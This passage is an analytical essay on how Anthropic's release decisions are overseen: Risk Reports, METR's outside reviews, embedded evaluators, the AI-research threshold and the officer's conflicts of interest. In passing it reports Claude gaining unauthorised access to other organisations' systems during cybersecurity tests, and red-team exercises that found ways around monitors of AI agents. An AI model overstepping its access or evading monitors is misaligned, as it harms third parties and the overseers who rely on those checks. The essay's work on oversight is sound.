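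Anthropic used its power less in the review of the August report's misalignment section. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that the company could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. However, they worked only from the company's internal version of the report, so they could test its reasoning but could not look for evidence that Anthropic had left out.

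The most promising protection may be the trust's power to demand an outside review of any Risk Report, which the officer does not control. The trust has had this power since April 2026, and Anthropic needs its approval to choose the reviewers. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the trust had not asked for a review of the August report and thought it should at least do so next time.

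### Grading its own homework

Williams and Freund, who published their assessment of version 3 through GovAI but wrote in their own names, were rather negative about it at first. They worried mainly that without the promise to pause, Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive as they studied the details. They had already doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and the old policy had let the company lower its safeguards if competitors didn't keep up.

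They compared three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the promise and paused, and so fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and offer something else in return. They preferred the last option because they thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep a commitment the company wouldn't follow in practice.

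They valued the Risk Reports most for covering models that Anthropic uses only internally and for explaining why the company went ahead. No other frontier developer was doing this in a structured way. They worried that competitors would copy the weaker commitments but not the reports.

Williams and Freund's sharpest criticism was that Anthropic judges itself. It sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and decides what to redact, and its policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances. Until that changes, they wrote, the company "will effectively be grading its own homework". Anthropic had argued that no established organisations existed to do the reviews. Williams and Freund replied that it could help create them, for instance by committing in advance to work with them.

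They also suggested requiring the board's approval before Anthropic releases any model above a certain capability level. That would address the problem of the officer's combined roles more directly than wider publication, because someone other than the two executives would have to agree to the release. Anthropic has not adopted this as a general rule.

Williams and Freund last updated their assessment in March 2026, before the trust gained its power to demand reviews. By November, according to Amodei, Anthropic had also begun working with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company. Both changes let more people assess Anthropic's safeguards, but under version 3.4 the chief executive and the officer still decide whether those safeguards are enough.

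## The case for judges who do not answer to product leaders

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer run the company whose models they approve. Some critics agree that somebody has to judge whether safeguards are enough, but want a judge whose pay, promotion and reputation don't depend on the model's release.

Officers who answer to product leaders may lean toward approval without being dishonest. Suppose a company will release a model only if the chance of a serious flaw in its safeguards is below 5%, and the evidence would support any figure from 3% to 8%. An officer who has spent a year with the launch team can settle on 4% in good faith. A delay would upset colleagues and customers immediately, whereas the harm from a wrong approval is unlikely, could come much later and would mostly fall on strangers. If the officer settles every doubtful case this way, the company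 will regularly release models that someone with no stake in the launch would have held back on the same evidence.

### Independent posts inside the company

Banks have more experience with this problem. The US Federal Reserve requires large bank holding companies to have a chief risk officer who reports directly to both the chief executive and a risk committee of the board, so directors don't depend on the chief executive for bad news. The company must also ensure that the officer's pay is consistent with an objective assessment of risk.

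An AI developer could copy both rules. At Anthropic, the officer's only specified contact with the board is shared with the chief executive, and OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group. If the board hired a chief risk officer, set that person's pay and had to agree to any dismissal, the officer could refuse to approve a model at much less personal risk. The officer would also have to stay out of building the safeguards to avoid recreating the old conflict.

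Pay is hard to fix at a young company, because much of it comes as shares. Suppose a chief risk officer holds shares worth ten times their annual salary, and a delay would lower the shares' value by 5%. Insisting on the delay would then cost the officer half a year's salary, no matter whom they report to. The company could pay the officer entirely in cash, but it might then struggle to recruit anyone good.

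A chief risk officer, in the second of the three lines, would still be part of management. Internal auditors, in the third line, would be outside it and usually report through the board's audit committee. They assess whether the company's risk management works. In a 2023 paper, Schuett expected them to find practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. Anthropic's policy already requires complaints about the conduct of the officer overseeing its safety framework to reach at least one board member, but it has no such rule for complaints about the chief executive, so an auditor would be a useful contact for those.

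Auditors would rarely rule on a particular model. They might find that the team certifying a filter also built it, or that nobody followed up on objections to the last Risk Report. Either finding would be a reason to doubt that the safeguards are adequate, and an auditor could reach it without knowing how strong the filter is. Schuett warned that audits slow a company down, that executives can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on auditors being able to recognise bad practice. The need for skill is probably the biggest obstacle at an AI developer, where bad practice can mean leaving out a prompting technique that few people outside the field know.

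A board risk committee has more formal power than a chief risk officer or internal auditors. OpenAI already has a similar committee, and Kolter's testimony about two requested delays suggests that it can slow a release. But directors usually work part-time and see mostly what management shows them. They would be better informed if the risk officer and auditors reported to them directly, so the three proposals work better together.

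Experts broadly supported these posts before most frontier safety frameworks existed. In 2023 Schuett and several colleagues sent a survey to 92 leading experts at AI companies, universities and civil society organisations, and 51 replied. They rated 50 practices for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most tasks. On average they agreed with all 50, including a chief risk officer, a board risk committee and an internal audit function. Almost all (98%) somewhat or strongly agreed that the companies should have third parties audit their models. The researchers had picked this small group, and respondents could approve of all 50 practices without considering what a company would give up to adopt them.

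### External review under Anthropic's policy

An outside reviewer doesn't need a reporting line to the board, because the company doesn't employ them. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out so much that an outside safety researcher couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. A report on a very dangerous model can therefore go without compulsory review if Anthropic publishes nearly all of it, which is reasonable, since anyone could then criticise it.

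The condition about the model is harder to defend because it depends on Anthropic's own conclusion and the officer interprets the threshold. The people under review therefore help decide whether the review is required. Outsiders can read the same evidence differently, as METR did when it found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

In April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request reviews, which lets it bypass both conditions. A review can cover all or part of a report, and it can be public or private. A trustee worried about a security weakness could therefore get a second opinion without revealing the weakness to thieves. Anthropic can also commission reviews voluntarily, and METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's February and August reports.

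Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting the board, but the trust must approve its choice. Reviewers need experience in testing models for dangerous abilities and in how those tests can mislead. They also need reasons to be candid, so a team whose revenue comes entirely from AI developers shouldn't be chosen. Reviewing organisations, individual reviewers and the reviewers' superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone who works there.

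Reviewers receive a nearly complete report. Anthropic can redact a passage from their copy only to obey the law or protect its legal rights, not because it fears a leak. The reviewers must address whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks, how strong its reasoning is, whether they disagree with any key claims, and how Anthropic could reduce the risk further. They also assess the redactions in the public version, including whether any redacted passage is relevant to a disagreement.

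METR (2026) checked five redactions in an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It concluded that publishing the passages would have had downsides for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, though it had a reservation about one redaction. Readers can't check this themselves, but they can at least rely on someone other than the company that made the cuts.

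Anthropic doesn't promise to do anything in particular if a reviewer disagrees. It intends the reviewers' judgements to carry weight with the public and its own staff, so ignoring them would mostly cause embarrassment. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the February report's conclusion on automated research without the evidence that emerged after the release. If that evidence had been alarming, the review rules would not have required Anthropic to withdraw Opus 4.6, which was already on sale.

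METR protected its review from being softened. It published the original along with a version that took account of Anthropic's planned corrections, and recommended the original to readers, who could then see how weak the evidence was when Anthropic made its decision.

### Evaluators who work inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that frontier developers host evaluators with access like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for its rivals. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that these evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to employees. Someone reviewing a Risk Report sees a finished argument, whereas an embedded evaluator might notice that a team had quietly dropped a test because the model kept failing it.

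METR has a six-person team at Anthropic. According to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, METR's staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

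METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. The company can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may publicly describe the redactions and call them unjustified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

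METR's earlier arrangements with companies were much weaker. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. None of them had the right to approve the final report, but any of them could have withdrawn partway through without the public finding out. METR admitted that it depends on good relations with the companies. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Anthropic's veto over the review by Jurkovic and colleagues also dated from before the new terms.

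The new terms may not yet cover all of METR's work at Anthropic. In its November assessment of how much AI is speeding up research there, METR wrote that the company could redact any non-public information, a far broader right than one limited to a short list of categories. METR may have agreed to that project on different terms. Readers should check the redaction statement on each assessment, since the October announcement doesn't tell them what Anthropic could remove from a particular one.

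Accenture, a consulting company, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named. Its specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists SecureBio, which works on biological risks, as an evaluator and mentions early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

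Preparing for outside scrutiny can expose a problem before that scrutiny begins. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had reached the internet, and found three in which it had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff discovered in August, while gathering material to share with METR, that the search had missed some transcripts. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident.

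Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity. An internal officer could have ordered a second search, but staff came across the missing transcripts only because they had to hand over their records.

Other companies have made a similar promise. According to Anthropic's summary, the signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. As described, a company could meet that pledge either with a short review by an auditor or by hosting a team like METR's. OpenAI's embedded assessors, for example, seemed in November to have much narrower access than METR has at Anthropic.

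That November, Amodei outlined possible legislation for frontier AI based on five principles: risk assessment requirements, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on speed to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole. If a law required embedded evaluators, a company couldn't simply send them away after a bad report, as it could if it had invited them voluntarily.

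### What an outsider can know

Karnofsky's account of building the filters against weapons misuse showed how much an insider knows that is never written down. Six people can't follow all the decisions at a large company, and colleagues may choose their words more carefully around someone who publishes reports. An outsider can also mistake a justified shortcut for sloppy work.

But outsiders have found important weaknesses quickly when companies let them in. METR's *Updates* page lists two exercises in 2026 in which staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that watch for misbehaviour by a company's AI agents. Both exposed several new vulnerabilities. One was at Anthropic, and the other was at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. The people who build a monitoring system know it best, which can make it harder for them to imagine a way around it.

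Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of loss-of-control risk is too young for anyone to verify companies' safety claims, most of which are too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra thinks outsiders should concentrate on producing evidence and publishing as much of it as they can.

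There is a good argument against replacing one trusted judge with another. If an evaluator reports only that the safeguards are adequate, the public still has to trust a stranger's opinion, and a company could look for a friendly evaluator. If the evaluator publishes the evidence and methods, other scientists can find mistakes and learn which evaluators are good. Anthropic's heavy redactions in METR's November assessment are therefore a serious problem.

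### Who could stop a release

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, partly because METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks, but those examiners have legal authority. A bank can't make them leave, and their agency can order it to change its conduct.

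Gyges is right about this difference, but the evaluators can still be useful. Even an evaluator who can't block a release can warn directors and the public that the company is about to make a mistake, or has already made one. Public warnings have more force now that Anthropic can't veto them. They work best before a release, but METR's reviews of Risk Reports have come out long afterwards.

The company could give an outside evaluator's judgement more force without giving the evaluator a veto. For instance, if the evaluator thought the safeguards inadequate, the company could require the board and the trust to approve the release. The chief executive and the officer could then no longer overrule a serious objection by themselves. Anthropic already requires approval from both bodies when a Risk Report relies heavily on the risks that competitors' models pose.

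Giving outsiders a full veto is also dangerous, because an evaluator who is independent of the company's profits still has a personal stake in the decision. People would blame the evaluator for approving a model that caused a disaster, but nobody would thank them for approving one that helped thousands of patients. The evaluator would therefore have good personal reasons to refuse whenever in doubt.

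This problem is smaller if the outsider judges only how large the risk is and whether the evidence supports that estimate. The board, which also has to consider the benefits, can then decide whether the risk is worth taking. Anthropic covers both questions in one Risk Report and has the chief executive and the officer answer both. If different people answered them, a company that wanted to accept a high risk would have to do so openly instead of finding reasons to call the risk low.

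### Who pays the outsider

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture directly. In its announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better, but neither exists yet. Accenture is also a major Anthropic customer and has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

Their commercial ties began before the evaluation work. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Faculty was already working with both Anthropic and OpenAI on AI safety, according to eWEEK's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition* (2026). That work gives Faculty relevant experience but also a relationship to protect. If Faculty's evaluators reported that Claude was unsafe, they would harm a product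 that their parent company, Accenture, helps its clients use.

Accenture might therefore struggle to qualify as a reviewer of Risk Reports, because Anthropic's rules exclude organisations with a financial interest in the company. An individual evaluator's career may depend on a manager who values the partnership, even if, as Anthropic could argue, a consultancy with many clients can easily afford to lose one partner. People doubt internal officers because of the same pressure.

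Listed companies also pay their own auditors, and investors still find the audits useful. But American law bars an audit firm from selling many other services to the companies it audits. Anthropic could set a similar rule for its evaluators without waiting for government money, though it would probably have to end either its commercial partnership with Accenture or Accenture's evaluation work.

METR is much less exposed to pressure from AI companies. It is funded mainly by donations, refuses money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers. It does use a significant amount of free access to developers' models, which a company could withdraw. In August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months, so a developer probably couldn't threaten its survival. It is still small compared with a partnership whose members plan to invest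 a combined $2 billion.

METR's social ties are harder to remove. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that an accountant who had lived with or dated people at a client would generally have to step aside. Anthropic's rules for reviewers exclude family, partners and housemates, but not friends, former partners or people who share an office.

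Few people know how to test frontier models, and many of them have worked or studied together, so a strict rule against such ties would shrink a small pool further. A government inspectorate would have the same problem because it would recruit from that pool. Friends can still criticise each other's work, as METR's reviews show, but METR admits that it needs good relations with the companies, which is a reason to want more than one evaluator. If several organisations with different backers published their evidence, one that was too lenient would be easier to spot.

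## Can rules settle whether safeguards are enough?

If a framework could state exactly when a model becomes dangerous and what protections it then needs, nobody would need a trusted judge inside or outside the company. An auditor could compare the test results with the text. Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows how far rules can replace judgment, because the company has tried to define it with numbers and had to apply it several times in 2026.

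### The decision on Claude Opus 4.6

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, version 2.2 of its policy was still in force. The policy's research threshold was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write a case identifying the main dangers from a model with misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them. On February 10 Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that reaching this conclusion took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

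Anthropic did have tests with numerical scores. For one suite of research tasks, the designer chose a cutoff of 0.6, and a score below it would let Anthropic rule out that a model matched an entry-level researcher or engineer. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. In another suite, the model reached or came close to the maximum score on most tasks. In the model's system card, quoted by lifearchitect (2026) in *The Memo*, Anthropic acknowledged that most of the automated tests no longer helped to rule out that the model had reached that level.

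A score of 0.613 doesn't show that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, because a model that did well on the test might still be unable to do a researcher's whole job. A low score could show that a model was below the threshold. An auditor could record that Opus 4.6 had scored above 0.6, but deciding whether 0.6 was the right line, and what to conclude when a test stops being useful, required judgement.

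Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether the model, with better tools built around it, was more likely than not to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none thought so. Staff said the model couldn't manage a week-long, ambiguous task by itself and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities.

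METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains how Anthropic arrived at "none". Five of the 16 staff first gave other answers. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. One of them never answered the actual question. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that staff had felt strong pressure. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more danger, so it could correct mistakes only in that direction.

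The lowest available answer was "unlikely", meaning anything below 50%. The result would have looked the same whether all 16 people had put the chance at 2% or at 45%. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write any percentage. Anthropic could easily do that, but someone would still have to decide what chance was low enough.

METR rated five of the main claims in this part of the Risk Report. It agreed with four and was uncertain about one, but it found significant problems in the reasoning behind three of them. A record of the verdicts alone would have left out METR's view that the evidence was inadequate.

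Anthropic had also promised a report on sabotage risk for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it wrote one for Opus 4.6 without having to settle whether the model had crossed the threshold. That report covered much of what the threshold would have required. Taking a precaution without waiting for an answer is a good way to handle a question the evidence can't settle, but it is easier when the precaution is a report than when it is a pause. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to release the model under ASL-3 but that its decision-making system had broken down.

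### What the policy's numbers can settle

Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the old research threshold. Under the current wording, a model crosses the new threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates progress. Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as "double the rate of progress" and gives a worked example.

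In the example, a normal year brings a ninefold gain, from three times as much computing power for training and algorithms that are three times as efficient. Because these gains multiply from year to year, doubling the rate of progress would bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81-fold in one year. An 18-fold gain is twice as large as a ninefold gain, but it represents progress at only about 1.3 times the normal rate.

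Suppose computing power still grows threefold in the fast year. Algorithms must then supply the remaining 81 ÷ 3 = 27-fold gain, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress, since 27 = 3 × 3 × 3. Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI which doubles overall progress through better software must speed up algorithmic discoveries by perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the speed of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so labour must become nine times as productive for discoveries to come three times as fast.

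Anthropic's February survey suggests that doubled productivity need not mean doubled progress. The median respondent thought Opus 4.6 had doubled their productivity, but Anthropic's best estimate, in which it had low confidence, was that progress had been fairly steady over the previous year.

An auditor could repeat all of this arithmetic without knowing anything about AI. The inputs are harder.

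| Part of the threshold | What an auditor can calculate | What somebody has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Normal rate of progress | The yearly gain over a given period | When AI began to contribute significantly, since the normal period ends there |
| Current rate | The rise in test scores since a given date | Which tests and models to count, and whether they measure useful ability |
| Comparison | Whether one rate is at least twice the other | How fast progress would be today without AI |
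| Cause | Growth in staff and computing power | Whether automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling |
| Outlook | Nothing until later | Whether the trend is likely to accelerate further |

Anthropic has also made the condition on the current rate stricter. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in force from April, progress had to be double what the company would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4 adds that it must also be double the fastest rate Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. If a normal year brought a ninefold gain but the fastest stretch brought twelvefold, the required gain would rise from 9 × 9 = 81-fold to 12 × 12 = 144-fold. The outlook condition is stricter too. In April, the condition was met if the trend "could" lead to greater acceleration, but since July this has had to seem likely.

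Using the fastest stretch makes sense, because a company recovering from a slow patch might otherwise mistake the recovery for acceleration. But the change took effect on July 8, and Anthropic's August Risk Report assessed its models as of a week later, so they were harder to place above the threshold than they would have been in June. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

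### METR's estimate for October 2026

METR was the first outside organisation to measure this acceleration with extensive access to Anthropic's data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half people worked on it full-time for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal figures on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

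METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain, improving 1.3 times as fast would bring about a 17-fold gain in a year, and improving 3 times as fast would bring a 729-fold gain. The policy's 81-fold gain falls between the two.

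Most of the evidence behind this conclusion is redacted, but METR was able to publish a calculation based on the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

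The figure also depends on which models are included. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Adding Anthropic's newest unreleased models raised the figure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, compares the 1.9 with an earlier estimate of about 1.7 that excluded them.

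Anthropic could remove this uncertainty by naming the index, the models and the method in its policy. The rule would then give a single number that anyone with the scores could check. But it might be the wrong number, and an officer who saw that would have no authority to depart from it.

The cause of the speed-up is even harder to settle in advance. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%. This estimate was subjective, with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on the share. In informal polls, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence.

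The 80% figure could decide whether Anthropic has reached its threshold. If the old rate of progress is 1, the current rate is 2, and AI caused 80% of the increase, then progress without AI would now run at 1.2. The current rate is about 1.7 times that, which is short of double. For AI to double the rate on this basis, overall progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate. On this reading, METR's central figures put Anthropic below its threshold.

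But the policy separately requires that the doubling be plausibly due to automation and not to extra staff or computing power. That requirement would be nearly pointless if the comparison had already removed those other causes. Anthropic may therefore mean a simple comparison with the old trend, in which case the same figures put the company right at the threshold. Anthropic could clarify this with one more sentence, and until it does, the Responsible Scaling Officer has the power to interpret the wording. Clearer wording still wouldn't help anyone determine whether the true share is 80% or 50%.

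### From "not yet" to "met"

In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic estimated that AI was speeding up its research substantially, though by less than double. It was also less confident than before that the threshold had not been met, SiliconANGLE reported. According to Brinsa, Anthropic expressed more doubt in the private version that METR read. Its central estimate there was a speedup of just under two times, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

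METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In the policy's example, an acceleration of 1.97 corresponds to a yearly gain of about 76-fold, compared with 81-fold for an acceleration of two. That difference is negligible given the wide uncertainty METR later reported.

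Someone checking procedure could confirm that 1.97 is less than 2 and that the published sentence was accurate. That sentence would still have misled readers about how close Anthropic thought it was to the threshold. Anthropic's conclusion also matters because outside review can become compulsory only once it decides that a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic let METR review the section anyway, and METR found it plausible that the July models had already crossed it.

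The disagreement became public in November. Early that month Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, wrote in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who had neither joined METR's project nor seen the unredacted report, concluded from the published assessment and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed it. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

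The policy allows this, because the threshold can be crossed when Anthropic "observes or expects" doubled progress. Acting on a forecast is the cautious choice, since a company that waits for proof may not have its safeguards ready until after the acceleration has begun. But the statement also left open whether the July models had crossed the threshold, and an outsider can't check an expectation as easily as a test score.

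Mowshowitz predicted in August that a developer whose model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. Anthropic's conduct only partly fits this prediction. It made the threshold harder to cross in July, but in November it declared the threshold met, although the evidence left room to keep arguing otherwise. Companies that understate known risks to investors can face lawsuits, so the share sale may have encouraged candour as much as the safety policy did.

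Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who had handed over the post of Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, held it again by November 2026. In a reply to METR that Brinsa describes, he wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He had the power to interpret the threshold but was unsure of the size of the speed-up, which the threshold depends on. He also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

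### Finding out how often judges agree

If independent experts who see the same evidence nearly always reach the same decision, it matters little which expert decides, and a company could eventually write down what they do as a rule. If they often differ, the decision depends on who holds the job. Nobody appears to have tested how often experts agree about the thresholds in safety frameworks.

The existing disagreements are suggestive but don't answer the question. Most, but not all, of METR's team agreed on the doubling. Kwa, another METR researcher, published a model of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers and noted that colleagues disagreed with its assumptions and conclusion. Mowshowitz recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But these people had seen different evidence at different times, so nobody can tell how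 much they would still have disagreed if they had all read the same files.

A proper test would give several qualified people the same confidential evidence on the same models, including close cases, and have them answer separately. Suppose two judges each assess 20 models, and each finds that two have crossed a threshold. They agree on 18 of the 20, or 90%, but they flagged three models between them and agreed on only one of those. Since each judge says "not crossed" 90% of the time, they would be expected to agree on 82% of models by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance agreement, is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

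The judges should also write down the estimates behind their decisions, such as the rate of progress and the share they attribute to AI. If they agree on the numbers but not the verdict, the problem is the wording of the threshold, which the company can fix. If they disagree about the rate, they need better measurements. METR has recommended tracking algorithmic efficiency over time and the amount spent on research inputs.

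Disagreements about the cause would be the hardest to resolve. METR has run randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, and a developer could run a similar trial by withholding AI tools from randomly chosen research projects. This would show how much AI speeds up the work, but not whether the extra experiments lead to better models.

Rules could still replace some of the judgments that people now make. In version 3.4, Anthropic suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger less demanding precautions. For example, the company could require outside review whenever the top of the confidence interval for its rate of progress reaches double. METR's interval ran up to 2.8, so the rule would have applied, and any auditor could have confirmed that. This trigger would cause false alarms, which are tolerable when the response is a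 review. A company is unlikely to accept the same trigger for halting a training run, so somebody would still have to weigh the evidence for that decision.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of any part of a Risk Report, which gives Anthropic a way to start measuring how much reviewers agree. Under version 3.4, however, each section needs only one reviewer, and different reviewers may take different sections. The trust could ask two organisations to assess the section on automated research separately, and publish how much their answers differed.

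## Can an officer inside the company resist pressure to release?

An officer may conclude that a model's safeguards are too weak and still approve its release, because refusing would mean defying the chief executive, disappointing colleagues and perhaps losing money. A framework's text can't show whether an officer would resist that pressure. More useful evidence includes who has held these jobs, what staff and money they had, and what happened when a company withheld a release.

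### Who has held the posts

Only two people appear to have held the officer post at Anthropic, both of them among its seven co-founders. OpenAI has changed its Head of Preparedness more often and left the job without a permanent holder for months.

| Post | Holder | Period | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | Sam McCandlish | Until October 2024 | Chief technology officer |
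| | Jared Kaplan | From October 2024 | Chief science officer |
| | Sam McCandlish | Again by November 2026 | Became chief architect in October 2025 |
| OpenAI: Head of Preparedness | Aleksander Madry | October 2023 to July 2024 | Professor at MIT, on leave; moved to research on reasoning |
| | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July 2024 to 2025 | Later head of recruiting |
| | No permanent holder | 2025 to early 2026 | |
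| | Dylan Scandinaro | From February 2026 | Came from Anthropic |

Both of Anthropic's officers have had senior jobs in model development. As chief science officer, Kaplan helped direct the research that makes Claude more capable. McCandlish's move to chief architect put him closer to the training of large models. If he still has that job, he is ruling on models he helped to make.

The officer also has a lot of money at stake. Each co-founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit, so there are about 17 billion shares in total and each co-founder owns roughly 1.4%. As a co-founder, the officer owns about $1.4 billion for every $100 billion of Anthropic's valuation. The founders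 have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave the officer about $280 million. If a delay lowered the share price by 5%, the officer would lose about $14 million of that for every $100 billion of valuation.

Wealth and status can also make someone harder to pressure. A hired manager who defies the chief executive may lose a career, whereas a co-founder who did so would still be rich and have a say in the company through the founders' joint vote. Anthropic's officers are probably more independent of Dario Amodei than an ordinary employee would be, but less independent of the company itself.

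Kaplan's public comments illustrate the difficulty. Anthropic named him Responsible Scaling Officer sixteen months before it dropped its promise to pause. After the change, PC Gamer reports, he told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments had not made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He may well be right about competitors, but a chief executive would make the same argument, and the policy gives only the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer the job of proposing changes to it.

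Neither company appears to publish how many people support these posts or how much they can spend. In 2024 Anthropic advertised for a Head of Responsible Scaling, which suggests that a co-founder with another senior job couldn't do all the work. In 2023 OpenAI publicly promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a different safety team, which researched how to control superhuman AI, but it dissolved the team less than a year later. A budget figure is useful only if the company also reports whether it spent the money.

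Anthropic could easily afford a large oversight staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion and its cash at $131 billion. An office costing $100 million a year would take about 0.15% of annual revenue at that rate. He also puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, or about twelve years of revenue at the same rate. Anthropic can pay for that only if it keeps growing quickly, and it grows by selling access to better models. An officer who delayed a major release for six months would be interfering with the growth Anthropic needs to meet those commitments.

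### Turnover at OpenAI

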